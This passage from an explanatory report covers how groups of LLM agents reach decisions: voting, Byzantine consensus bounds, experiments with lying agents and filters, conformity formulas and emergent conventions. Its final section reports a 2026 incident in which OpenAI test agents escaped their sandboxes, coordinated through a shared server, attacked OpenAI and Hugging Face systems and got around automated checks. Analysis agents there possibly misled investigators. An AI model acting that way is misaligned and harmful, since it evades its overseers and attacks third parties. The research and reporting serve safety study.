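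The way agents talk may matter more than the length of their discussion. *Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Knop, Hendriks and Sturm, 2026), a paper for the European Conference on Information Systems, classified what agents contributed to a group discussion and compared it with human groups. The agents worked together effectively, but when one asked the others for their opinions, they quickly agreed and skipped the stage in which people usually examine and develop a proposal. The researchers call this "affirmation-first" and distinguish it from the social pressure that produces similar failures among people. If the kettle firm's buying agent asked, "What do you all think of Supplier B?", the purchasing manager might learn very little from four approving replies.

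The simplest remedy is to have every agent write its own answer before it reads the others'. This raised accuracy by 3.3 points in Kaesberg and colleagues' tests. A stricter version, in which agents could communicate only by reading each other's solutions from the previous round, raised it by 7.4 points. Telling agents to be more critical had no reliable effect.

### Matching the procedure to the decision

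For a choice among fixed options, the evidence favours independent answers followed by a simple vote. But if tests show that one model is clearly better than the rest, the operator may do better to use it alone. A ranked vote is useful when there are three or more options and the firm would accept a compromise. Approval voting is a poor choice for agents that approve almost everything. For a quantity, such as how many kettles to order, agents can average their estimates.

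Discussion is best kept for questions on which the first answers differ. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, that was 1,040 of the 4,900 questions, so a group that discussed only those would avoid most of the discussion. Requiring agreement makes more sense when a false "yes" would be worse than a delay, for example when agents must confirm that a document contains a safety certificate. A judge or leader suits work such as writing a plan, where the best result may combine parts of several proposals and there are no simple answers to count. In Kaesberg's tests, the judge procedure scored highest on the murder mysteries with the small model and on StrategyQA with the large one, but when a judge decides, its mistakes become the group's.

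The experiments used questions with known answers, mostly small or older models, and agents that were not trying to deceive one another. A firm's decisions often have no known correct answer, and the agents have to carry them out. For these decisions, voting and judging have a practical advantage that accuracy scores don't measure. The vote count or the judge's ruling shows exactly what the group decided and when, while agreement in conversation can leave both unclear. Knowing both is useful if someone later wants to revoke the decision.

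None of these procedures can supply information that no agent has. Before placing an order that is hard to cancel, the kettle firm would gain more from having one agent read Supplier B's full offer than from adding five voters.

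## Reaching agreement when some agents fail or lie

A vote settles a question only if every agent counts the same ballots. An agent that crashes partway through may have sent its ballot to only some of the others, and an agent that lies can send each of them a different one. Networks of ordinary computers have the same problem, and computer scientists had worked out much of the theory by the mid-1980s.

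### The consensus problem

In distributed computing, consensus means that all correct participants settle on one permitted value. A correct participant is one that follows the procedure throughout. Each participant starts with a proposal, exchanges messages with the others and eventually decides. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, give the three standard guarantees:

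- Agreement: no two correct participants decide on different values.
- Validity: if a correct participant decides on a value, a correct participant proposed it.
- Termination: every correct participant eventually decides.

If validity were not required, the kettle firm's agents could meet the other two conditions by always deciding on Supplier A, whatever they had proposed. If termination were not required, they could meet the rest by never deciding. Termination is a form of liveness, the property that a procedure eventually produces a decision.

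A fourth rule is that each participant decides only once. The formal model in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) gives each participant a "write-once" output register. A participant can change its choice any number of times before writing its decision there, but not afterwards.

Using this model, Fischer and colleagues assumed that messages can take any length of time to arrive and that participants have no clocks for setting deadlines. They proved that no procedure of this kind can guarantee a decision if even one participant might stop without warning, because the others can't tell whether it has stopped or is merely slow. Real systems avoid this problem by assuming a limit on delays, but a good limit is hard to choose for language models. Ruan and colleagues tested three models on competition mathematics problems. The fastest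 took 5.8 seconds per round and the slowest took 370.6, so a one-minute limit would have excluded a model that was still working.

### Why a decision is final

Participants act on a decision at different times and don't check it again before each step. Fischer and colleagues give the example of a database run by several computers, which must all either save the results of a transaction or discard them. If one computer saves the results and another later switches to discarding them, the database becomes inconsistent. In the kettle firm, the payments agent might pay Supplier B at 10:41 because the group chose B at 10:40. If the group could then switch to Supplier A at 10:45, an agent that read only the later decision would prepare for a delivery from the wrong company, even though both agents had followed a decision of the group. When decisions are final, every agent that learns of one learns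 the same thing, no matter when it checks.

The rule protects wrong decisions as well as right ones. When the purchasing manager discovers on Wednesday that the kettles have no safety certificate, the consensus procedure has no step for undoing Monday's decision. The group can only make a second decision that supersedes the first.

Finalising a decision too early does more harm when the agents are language models, because some of them change their answers often. In an example from Ruan and colleagues, three agents answer a problem with 17, 17 and 13. After they read one another's reasoning, one of the agents that answered 17 switches to 13, which is correct. A group that had finalised its first majority would be stuck with 17. How often agents switch depends on the model. On 100 general-knowledge questions, Llama 3.1 8B changed 64 answers after such an exchange, while DeepSeek-R1 changed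 one.

Ruan and colleagues therefore replace strict agreement with a weaker condition, under which the group may output several answers over time as long as each is at least as good as the one before. This works for a mathematics problem, where the reader can discard the earlier answer, but not for a purchase, because the firm can't recover a deposit it paid based on the first answer when a better one arrives.

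### One liar among three

The best-known result on lying participants, proved in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980), is that N participants can always reach agreement despite B liars only if N is at least 3B + 1. The same researchers later described the problem in terms of the generals of a Byzantine army, some of them traitors, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). This is why an agent that may behave in any way, including lying, is called Byzantine. In the classical setting, every message arrives, and the receiver knows who sent it and can tell when a message is missing. But messages carry no signatures, so an agent can misreport what another agent told it.

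The smallest group in which agreement can fail has three agents, one of which lies. Suppose the buying agent tells the stock and payments agents either to switch to Supplier B or to stay with Supplier A, and those two then compare the instructions they received. The honest receivers should all make the same choice even if the buying agent lies, and they should follow its instruction if it is honest.

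| Message | Case 1: the payments agent lies | Case 2: the buying agent lies |
|---|---|---|
| Buying agent to stock agent | Switch | Switch |
| Buying agent to payments agent | Switch | Stay |
| Payments agent's report to stock agent | "It told me to stay" | "It told me to stay" |

The stock agent receives identical messages in both cases, so it can't tell the cases apart. It has to switch in case 1, because the buying agent is honest, and therefore has to switch in case 2 as well. By the same argument, the payments agent has to stay if the buying agent tells it to, even when the stock agent reports the opposite. So in case 2 the stock agent switches and the payments agent stays, which means two honest agents have reached different decisions.

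Requiring agents to stay when reports conflict doesn't help, because in case 1 the payments agent could then make the stock agent ignore an honest instruction. More messages don't help either, because the liar can keep sending each honest agent what that agent would have received in the other case. Pease and colleagues proved that this works for any number of rounds. Lamport and colleagues warn that informal arguments like this are often wrong in this field, and they rely on the formal proof.

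Adding a fourth participant, the pricing agent, solves the problem. The buying agent sends its instruction to the other three agents, each of them repeats what it heard to the other two, and each follows the majority of the three versions it now holds. If the payments agent lies, the stock and pricing agents each hold two true versions and one false one, so both follow the true one. If the buying agent lies by telling two agents to switch and one to stay, all three hold the same three versions, so they still agree and all switch.

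### Where 3B + 1 comes from

We can derive the bound for larger groups by asking how big a quorum has to be, meaning the number of agents whose support a decision needs. A quorum Q has to meet two conditions. The honest agents must be able to form one without the liars, who may refuse to take part, so Q can be at most N − B. And any two quorums must have at least one honest agent in common, because otherwise the liars could support one decision in one half of the group and a different decision in the other. Two quorums share at least 2Q − N agents, and this has to exceed B:

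2Q − N > B, so Q > (N + B)/2.

Both conditions can hold only if N − B > (N + B)/2, which simplifies to N > 3B. Ten agents can therefore tolerate three liars with a quorum of seven, but nine agents can't, because a quorum would still need seven agents and only six would be honest.

Procedures based on quorums need 3B + 1 participants to tolerate B liars, and Lamport and colleagues show that no other procedure can manage with fewer. If a procedure worked with 3B participants, three agents could each simulate B of them and reach agreement even if one of the three lied, which is impossible.

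Tolerating more liars also takes many more messages. In Lamport and colleagues' procedure, agents repeat what they heard, then what others reported hearing, and so on for B + 1 rounds. Passing on one agent's instruction takes 9 messages among four agents with one liar, and 3,609 among ten agents with three. An ordinary program can send these with almost no computation, but having a language model write and read each one would take considerable computation.

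The bound no longer applies if each agent signs its messages in a way that no other agent can forge. The payments agent in case 1 then can't claim that the buying agent told it to stay, because it has no signed message to that effect. In case 2, the two receivers can show each other the contradictory instructions that the buying agent signed, recognise it as the liar and both fall back on a default. Pease and colleagues showed that, with such signatures, honest participants can agree on what everyone said however many liars there are. If they then decide by majority vote, the honest participants still have to outnumber the liars, which takes at least 2B + 1 participants in total.

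In either setting, the operator has to guess B in advance. This is hard for a fleet of copies, because a document that misleads one may mislead them all.

### What happens when models negotiate

These theorems show that a suitable procedure exists, but not that language models will follow one when simply asked to agree. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) uses a simple game to test whether they do. Each honest agent starts with a random number between 0 and 50. In every round it sends the whole group a number and a short justification, reads the others' messages, and votes to stop or continue. The game ends when two-thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds without a result. The group reaches valid consensus if all honest agents hold the same number and one of them started with it. The agents have no reason to prefer one number over another.

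When no agent lies, ordinary software could solve this game in one exchange, for example by having every agent adopt the smallest number, but the language models reached valid consensus in only 41.6% of 600 runs without liars. The share fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of 16. Most failures were of liveness, meaning the agents ran out of rounds before agreeing.

Mentioning possible liars seemed to make groups worse at reaching agreement. When agents running on Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models, were warned that malicious agents might be present, their groups reached valid consensus in 59.1% of runs, compared with 75.4% without the warning, and they took about twice as long. But the agents who weren't warned were told that everyone was honest and that they should trust one another. The gap therefore combines the harm from the warning with the benefit of the reassurance,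 and the experiment can't separate the two.

The researchers then added between one and four liars to groups of eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. Even one liar made valid consensus much rarer. The liars mostly prevented the group from finishing and seldom led it to an invalid result. The voting rule made this easier because the two-thirds threshold counted the liars too, so with three or four liars, all eight honest agents had to vote to stop. For the kettle firm, failing to finish would usually be less harmful than reaching an invalid result, since the firm would keep its current supplier. The experiment required the liars to send everyone the same message, so they couldn't use the trick that defeats three agents.

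These percentages are probably a poor guide to how today's best models would perform. Both models were small and came from one family, and the larger reached valid consensus in 67.4% of the liar-free runs, compared with 15.8% for the smaller, so stronger models may do much better still. All the liars also followed one strategy. The lack of stakes could have made agreement harder or easier. Agents that choose a supplier can give reasons for their choice, which could help them converge, whereas nothing makes 17 a better number than 31. But they may also have conflicting goals, which would make agreement harder.

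### Filtering the messages

Two other experiments from 2026 let the models keep talking to each other but limit what each agent takes from the conversation. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) used a similar number game with 15 honest agents running on Llama 3.2 3B, an even smaller model. Before an agent reads the others' numbers, a program removes the B lowest and the B highest. If B is 1 and the numbers are 2, 21, 23, 24 and 49, the agent reads only 21, 23 and 24 before proposing its next number.

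With 15 honest agents, the 3B + 1 bound allows up to seven liars. Groups without the filter often failed to agree with far fewer liars than that, and more rounds didn't help. With six liars, they never agreed in ten runs at each of three lengths (10, 20 and 30 rounds). The filter raised agreement to nearly 100% when every agent could communicate with every other. It added little in a sparser network, where agents already agreed most of the time without it.

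The operator doesn't need to know the exact number of liars. In one test, the program removed the six highest and six lowest numbers however many liars there were. Without this filter, groups agreed in six of ten runs when there were no liars, three of ten when there were two, and two of ten when there were four. With it, they agreed every time. The filter helped even groups without liars, which suggests that it works partly by narrowing the choice, as well as by removing lies.

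There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. First, the liars had instructions to push towards the ends of the range, which are the numbers the filter removes, and nobody told them about the filter. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a liar could evade it by proposing numbers inside the honest range. Second, they counted any shared number as valid consensus, even if no honest agent had started with it, so their success rates are not directly comparable with those of Berdoz and colleagues.

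A program can sort numbers but not arguments. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, therefore have each agent judge the answers it receives:

1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer between 0 and 1.
2. It sends the answer to its neighbours and scores each answer that it receives from them.
3. Of the answers that it scores below its own, it discards the worst, up to a fixed number F.
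4. It rewrites its own answer with the help of the remaining ones, or keeps it if none is better.
5. The agents repeat steps 2 to 4, six times in these experiments.

The network needs enough links for this to work. For any two separate groups of agents, at least one must contain an agent with F + 1 or more neighbours outside its group, so that discarding F answers can't cut both groups off.

The researchers compared this with an earlier method in which agents report how confident they are and the others give more weight to confident answers. Liars can defeat that method by always claiming full confidence. In a test with four honest GPT-5.6 Sol agents and three liars, the majority of the honest agents answered 10.0% of competition mathematics problems correctly under the earlier method and 93.3% under the new one. However, each honest agent had answered all of the problems correctly before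 the discussion, so they would have done better without it.

Discussion helped more when the agents had something to learn. Another set of mathematics problems was given to four Qwen3-4B agents, two weaker agents and one liar. The stronger agents scored about 68% on their own, and the honest agents' majority answer scored 73% to 75% after six rounds of discussion. The seven agents needed 91 model calls per question, instead of the seven needed without discussion.

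Lee and colleagues measured correct answers rather than consensus, and their method doesn't guarantee that all honest agents end up with the same answer. The method also depends on agents recognising a good answer when they read one. They often can in mathematics, but an overconfident agent may discard the correct answers and keep its own mistake. In the kettle firm, an agent couldn't score the claim "Supplier B delivers on time" by reasoning alone.

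### Who should run the protocol

An operator has two main designs. In the first, which Berdoz and colleagues used, the models negotiate and judge for themselves when they have agreed. In the second, the models write proposals and cast votes, while ordinary software collects them, checks signatures, counts the votes, enforces the deadline and records the result. The filter of Anand and Pappas is between the two, because software edits the messages but the models still choose the numbers.

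Negotiation lets models notice that two proposals are compatible, write a compromise, or bring up a fact that changes everyone's mind. Ordinary software can't do this, and it can't easily tell whether "use Supplier B" and "use Supplier B once the certificate arrives" are the same proposal. The operator can avoid that problem by giving each proposal a fixed text and a number, and having agents vote for the number.

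The evidence favours using software to establish agreement. Models that could not reliably settle on a number in 50 rounds are a poor substitute for a program that compares ballots. Nothing in a model enforces the rule that a decision is final, so an agent can always reopen the question after reading a new argument. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) treats the failures that Anand and Pappas found as evidence that the usual way of pooling agents' answers is "genuinely broken". That conclusion is strong for such a small model, but using software for the count adds very little overhead, even if better models turn out not to need it.

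Ruan and colleagues built a system in which a coordinator checks answers as they arrive and cancels unfinished work once enough agents have agreed for a set number of rounds. The system was 1.2 to 20 times faster than the methods they compared it with, and its accuracy stayed within 2.5% of that of those methods. It can handle agents that stop responding, but it was designed on the assumption that none of them lie.

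A single firm can deal with lying agents much more easily because it can run a shared log that all its agents use. If the stock and payments agents both read the buying agent's instruction from that log, the buying agent can't tell them different things. Dishonest agents can still cast bad votes, but an honest majority can outvote them. The 3B + 1 bound matters more when agents belong to different companies and no company trusts another to keep the log.

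The main objection to the software design is that it can make agents agree perfectly on a bad proposal. Lamport and colleagues wanted to ensure that a few traitors could not make the loyal generals adopt a bad plan, but they did not try to define a bad plan. They relied on a majority vote, reasoning that a few traitors can change the result only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither choice is clearly bad. This doesn't help if the honest participants are all wrong. Suppose all five of the kettle firm's agents propose Supplier B because none of them has read about the missing certificate. Agreement, validity and termination all hold, and validity requires the software to choose B because no honest agent has proposed anything else. The finality rule then makes the mistake harder to correct.

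The objection is correct, but the agents can't get the missing information by negotiating either. The firm can reduce the risk by restricting which proposals the software accepts. It could require every proposal for a new supplier to include a certificate number, which a program looks up in the issuer's register before any agent votes. This rule would have stopped the switch to Supplier B on Monday morning, but only if someone at the firm had thought to write it.

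## How groups settle on a choice without a procedure

Agents that can see one another's choices often end up agreeing without a vote, a leader or a rule for closing the discussion. Each agent looks at what the others are doing and adjusts, until nearly all of them are doing the same thing. The group can settle on an option that its members would have rejected if opinion had been evenly divided.

Suppose the kettle firm has grown to 50 branches, each with its own buying agent, and a shared page shows which supplier each agent uses. The agents slightly prefer Supplier A, but Supplier B offers a temporary discount and 48 of them switch. Once the discount ends, the only reason to stay with Supplier B is that most other agents use it. Whether the agents go back depends on how strong their preference for Supplier A is compared with their tendency to follow the majority.

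### A formula for conformity

Conformity is an agent's tendency to adopt the choice it sees most others make. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured it by showing agents a list of other agents' opinions and asking them to support one of two. For almost all the models and questions they tried, one formula gave a good fit to the probability that an agent picks the first option:

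P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

- m is the balance of opinion, meaning the number of agents that support the first option minus the number that support the second, divided by the total. It is 1 if all support the first, 0 if they are evenly divided, and −1 if all support the second.
- β is the strength of conformity. At 0, agents choose as if by tossing a coin. The larger β is, the smaller the majority that will sway almost every agent.
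- h is the bias. If it is positive, agents favour the first option, and they react to a balance of m as if it were m + h.
- tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between −1 and 1.

In a group of 50, one agent switching sides changes m by 0.04, so a bias of 0.1 has the same effect as two or three agents switching to the first option. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others while an outside field favours one direction.

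Take β = 2 and let Supplier A be the first option. The formula gives these chances that a buying agent picks Supplier A:

| Agents now using Supplier A | Weak preference for A (h = 0.1) | Stronger preference for A (h = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 of 50 (50%) | 60% | 77% |
| 20 of 50 (40%) | 40% | 60% |
| 15 of 50 (30%) | 23% | 40% |
| 10 of 50 (20%) | 12% | 23% |
| 2 of 50 (4%) | 4% | 8% |

The share of agents using Supplier A tends to grow when the chance is higher than that share and shrink when it is lower. With the stronger preference, the share grows from every starting point in the table. With the weak one, it grows if more than about 20 agents use Supplier A and otherwise shrinks until only about two still use it.

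### When a group can stay stuck

We can find the exact limit between these two cases. If every agent reconsiders once, a share P(m) of them will on average pick the first option and the rest will pick the second. The new balance is therefore 2P(m) − 1, which equals tanh[β(m + h)]. The group stops moving when the new balance is the same as the old one:

m = tanh[β(m + h)].

If β is 1 or less, this equation has a single solution, on the side that the bias favours, so the group always drifts back there. If β is greater than 1 and the bias is small, it has three solutions. The outer two are stable states, one on each side, and the middle one is a tipping point that groups on either side move away from. For the buying agents with the weak preference, the tipping point is at about 20 users of Supplier A.

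As the bias grows, the tipping point moves towards the state that the bias opposes. Eventually the two meet and that state disappears. Where they meet, both sides of the equation also change at the same rate as m changes. The left side has a slope of 1. The right side has a slope of β(1 − tanh²[β(m + h)]), which is β(1 − m²), since tanh[β(m + h)] equals m here. Setting this to 1 gives a balance of size √(1 − 1/β). Putting that back into the equation and solving for h gives the critical bias:

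h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. A group can stay in the state that its members' bias opposes if β is greater than 1 and the bias, ignoring its sign, is smaller than h_c. This is the same boundary that De Marzo and colleagues derive.

For β = 2, the critical bias is 0.707 − ½ × 0.881, or about 0.27. The buying agents would therefore stay with Supplier B after the discount if h = 0.1 but leave it if h = 0.3, though slowly at first. If all 50 reconsidered at once each round, the number using Supplier A would rise on average from two to four and then to five, and most would be back with Supplier A by the twelfth round.

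The calculation leaves out chance. In a real group, a chance run of choices could carry the agents past the tipping point, which is why physicists call such a state metastable. But with h = 0.1, about 18 of the agents would have to move to Supplier A against the odds.

### What nine models did

De Marzo and colleagues tested nine models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, in groups of 50 agents on 100 pairs of opposing opinions. Most pairs were political or social, and a few were trivial, such as pizza and pasta. At each step, a program picked one agent at random, showed it the other 49 agents' opinions in shuffled order and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory and weren't shown their own current opinion.

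Groups running on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, could get stuck on an option that evenly divided groups rejected, but only on some questions. When the options were "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", groups that started evenly divided always settled on the first. When 35 of the 50 agents started with the second, some groups settled on the first and others on the second, and when 45 did, virtually all groups stayed with the second. When the options were renewable energy and fossil fuels, the groups chose renewable energy from every starting point. Groups running on Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, did not get stuck on the gender question.

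The researchers then estimated β and h for every model and pair. According to the formula, groups could get stuck on more than 60% of the pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Gemini and about 30% with GPT-5 mini. To check this, they ran ten groups on each of 20 random pairs per model, with 95% of the agents starting on the side they were biased against. The formula correctly distinguished the pairs on which groups stayed on that side from those on which they returned to the side they favored.

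The paper calls the stuck state "misaligned" because the group chose the opposite of what it would have chosen from an even start. That choice isn't necessarily wrong. If the agents' bias were itself a mistake, conformity could keep the group in a better state than its members would otherwise have picked. The researchers also estimated the bias from how agents respond to other agents' opinions, so it may differ from the preference an agent would show if it saw no opinions.

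Larger models tended to conform more than smaller ones from the same family, although the difference was pronounced in only one of three families. Most models also leaned the same way on most topics, so mixing models may help as little here as it does in a vote.

### Why removing the cause does not restore the choice

Hysteresis means that a group stays in a state after the influence that put it there has gone. During the discount, the buying agents favoured Supplier B, so their bias was negative. When the discount ended, the bias returned to 0.1, but the group has two stable states at that value, and it stayed in the one where most agents use Supplier B. Each agent chose Supplier B because it saw nearly all the others using it, and then became part of the majority that the next agent saw.

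De Marzo and colleagues tested this with stubborn agents, which support one opinion whatever the others do. They added 35 of them to a group of 50 Gemma agents that had settled on gender self-identification. The group changed sides and did not change back when the stubborn agents left. On renewable energy, they added 225 stubborn agents to a group of 50. The group changed sides while the stubborn agents were there but returned to its earlier choice after they left.

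In another test, the researchers changed the number of stubborn agents step by step, from 30 on one side to 30 on the other and back again. With the same number of stubborn agents, the group could hold either opinion, depending on which side had been stronger before. The group had only 50 steps to settle after each change. If a step was one agent's update, as elsewhere in the study, that allowed about one update per agent, so some of the difference may come from groups that were still changing their opinions. The results with 35 and 225 stubborn agents don't depend on this short settling time.

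The formula also gives the number of stubborn agents needed to tip a group, because they count towards the balance that everyone else sees. With β at 2 and h at 0.1, about 15 stubborn users of Supplier B would be enough to tip 50 buying agents who all start with Supplier A. The group would stay with Supplier B even if the firm then removed those 15. Switching it back would take only about six stubborn users of Supplier A, because the agents themselves prefer A. De Marzo and colleagues report that in some cases, stubborn agents equal to less than 10% of the group were enough to tip it, but the 35 in their main demonstration made up two-fifths of the group once they were added.

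These agents had no memory, and the only record of the group's past was the list of current opinions that each agent read. Fresh instances given that list would therefore probably choose Supplier B again, just as restarted agents would follow a decision left in the log.

### Conventions that spread from pair to pair

Agents can also settle on a common choice when each one sees only its own partner. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, tested this with a naming game. In each turn, two of 24 agents each picked a name from a list of ten letters, gaining points if the names matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five turns. The instructions didn't mention a wider group, but within 15 rounds all the agents were using the same name, except in groups running on Llama 2, the oldest of the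 four models.

Some names won much more often than others, even when the agents had no preference at the start. The researchers traced the cause by giving Llama 3.1 70B agents only two names, Q and M. In their first turn, the agents picked each name about half the time, so a test of one agent's first choice would have shown no preference. After a match, they nearly always kept the name, and after a mismatch, they nearly always switched to their partner's. In the third turn, an agent that had played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, picked M 85% of the time. An agent with the reverse history picked Q only 45% of the time. This asymmetry made matches on M more common, which led more agents to use M.

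Next, the researchers let a group settle on one name and added committed agents that always used the other. The whole group switched once there were enough committed agents. The share needed ranged from 2%, or about one agent in a group of 48, to 67%, depending on the model and on which name the group had started with. Llama 3.1 70B groups abandoned their weaker name without any committed agents. In similar experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%.

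This range is too wide for operators to rely on a general figure for how many rogue agents a fleet can withstand. A larger fleet isn't necessarily safer from them. *Indirect tipping* (2026) tested populations of up to 10,000 and found that the share needed to overturn a convention approached a fixed value as the population grew.

### How group size changes the outcome

A group's size affects whether it can agree at all, as well as what it agrees on. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) had earlier used ten older models to run the experiment in which each agent sees everyone's opinion. They cancelled out small biases by randomly swapping the names of the two options. Whenever a group failed to agree completely, they split it into its two camps and started again with each. They had to split a group of 150 Llama 3 70B agents repeatedly until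 the parts were small enough to agree completely.

The largest group that could reach full agreement was estimated at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000. AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* compares these figures with the 150 to 200 people who can socialise effectively without rigid rules. The comparison is loose, since maintaining relationships is a different task from choosing between two letters given a complete list of everyone's choices.

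Such a limit arises because an agent sometimes picks the other option even when all its peers agree. With no bias, it does so with probability 1/(1 + e^{2β}), which for β = 2 is 1.8%, or about 18 agents in 1,000. Full agreement becomes unlikely once a group of N agents normally contains more than about one such dissenter, which happens when β is less than about ½ ln N. But at β = 2, about 980 of 1,000 agents would still be making the same choice. If they were a firm's buying agents, the firm would in practice have a new supplier, even though its agents had never fully agreed.

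Conformity also weakened in larger groups for most of these older models. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes this to the difficulty of reading a long list. In its tests, agents always followed a three-to-one majority at every list length, but they became worse at noticing a slight majority as the list grew. De Marzo and colleagues' 2024 study is evidence against that explanation, because it found no major drop in performance on simple counting tasks with longer lists. In their 2026 study, conformity in three newer models stayed the same or rose slightly as groups grew from 20 to 500 agents, while bias tended to weaken. Larger groups of such models may therefore be more likely to get stuck.

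In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of group size in a naming game with two words to choose from. An agent with a memory of five turns can have only 1,365 different memories in this game, so the researchers recorded how likely each model was to pick each word after each possible memory. They then used these probabilities to simulate large groups without running the models again. Direct runs with the models gave closely matching results.

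Outcomes were more predictable in larger groups. GPT-4o groups choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and 100% with 1,000. A word that happens to match early can spread through a small group, but these chance matches even out in a large one, so the model's own tendencies determine the outcome. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. For two of the 11 word pairs, large Llama groups never settled on a single word.

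A group could also choose the opposite of what a single agent preferred. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Tests with one agent or five would have predicted the wrong word. City St George's, the London university where two of the researchers work, points out that safety tests nearly always examine a single agent, and that those covering groups use one fixed size.

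### How far the results apply to working agents

De Marzo's agents had to choose between two short phrases, with no memory, no evidence and nothing at stake. They also could not see their own current opinion, which may have mattered most. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) had agents answer factual questions alone and then read the same wrong answer from three scripted peers. Agents running on Qwen3.5-4B switched to the wrong answer on 8% of questions when they could still see their own earlier, correct answer, and on 89% when it was hidden. An agent that can see what it chose earlier, and ideally why, may therefore conform much less than De Marzo's agents did.

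Llama 3.1 8B was among the less conformist models in De Marzo's study, but in Ni and Zou's it gave in on 90% of questions with its earlier answer in view. So β isn't a fixed property of a model, and a value measured on political opinions may be a poor predictor of how the same model chooses a supplier. Ni and Zou also found that when agents gave in, their internal activity often still represented the fact behind their original answer. An agent might name the wrong capital, for example, while still representing the right country. A unanimous group may therefore include agents that changed their answer but kept the information behind it.

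The experiment is closer to reality for an instance that has just started. It has no earlier answer of its own, and if it first reads a page showing what 49 others chose, it is in much the same position as De Marzo's agents. But it would usually have time to reason before choosing, whereas the researchers switched off or minimised step-by-step reasoning in the models that offered it. The two commercial models were also small, inexpensive versions. More reasoning could lead an agent to check the majority's choice, or it could give the agent arguments for joining the majority.

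Most working agents also have evidence. If every buying agent reads that Supplier B's kettles have no safety certificate, this should act like a large bias towards Supplier A, perhaps large enough for the agents to switch even if most of them use Supplier B. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) describes a similar threshold for questions with a right answer. Below a critical level of conformity, discussion can lead a group to that answer even if most members start out wrong. But in *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026), groups did better when agents joined a majority whose answer was better than their own, although one switch to a worse majority could wipe out what the group had gained from working together.

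Agents at work usually exchange reasons as well as choices, and the OpenAI agents that organised themselves in July 2026 were able to do so. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight small models revise a probability after reading another agent's estimate. How much the models revised their estimates depended on the wording of the message, and sometimes they moved away from the other agent's view. When Dhayalkar used these measurements to simulate groups of 10,000 agents, the groups based on four of the models became confident of false claims, however the agents were connected. A small drift in each exchange is enough to cause this, since a group whose average estimate starts at 0.3 and rises by 0.01 at every step is close to certainty after 70 steps.

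In Dhayalkar's account, a group's starting opinions mainly affect how long it takes to reach its final view, whereas De Marzo's groups could end up on either side depending on where they started. The two findings are compatible if a steady drift corresponds to a bias above the critical value. A group with such a bias can't get stuck on the side the model disfavours, but it also can't be persuaded to give up a false belief that the model favours.

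The numbers in these studies are therefore a poor guide to any particular fleet, but an operator can measure its own. The kettle firm could give copies of its buying agent a real purchasing decision and invented tallies of what the other branches had chosen, ranging from nearly all Supplier A to nearly all Supplier B. It could then estimate β and h from the share of copies that picked Supplier A at each tally. The copies should have the same memory, documents and time to reason as they have at work, and the firm should try several wordings, because De Marzo and colleagues found that changing the wording could move a question across the boundary.

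If the results showed that the agents could get stuck, the firm could hide the tally until each agent had recorded its own choice. It would also need to check who can add to the shared page. Agents respond to the majority they see, so a small minority could tip the group by posting much more often than the rest or under several names.

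## Agents that organised themselves in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to keep apart found a way to write to one another, and about 700 of them joined an attack on another firm. Nobody had given them a procedure for making decisions together. Unlike the agents in most of the conformity experiments, they could exchange reasons, divide up work and make rules for approving or blocking each other's plans.

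The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string, called the flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox (an isolated virtual computer), but all could install software from one shared server. Some began leaving messages there, and between 8 and 13 July they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. They later broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and got around automated checks along the way.

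### What the investigators could see

The most detailed evidence comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices with a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. They could match 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent whose transcript they had.

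Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the researchers had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol read and summarise them. These analysis agents made mistakes that the researchers sometimes took a while to notice, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. About 5% of the agents in the attack had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the researchers couldn't rule out that the model had misled them. Figures that depend on its classifications, including the count of 700 attackers, are therefore approximate.

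OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report on the same day. OpenAI had access to far more data, but it was describing its own failure and chose which messages to quote. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's account before publication or check its claims, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account.

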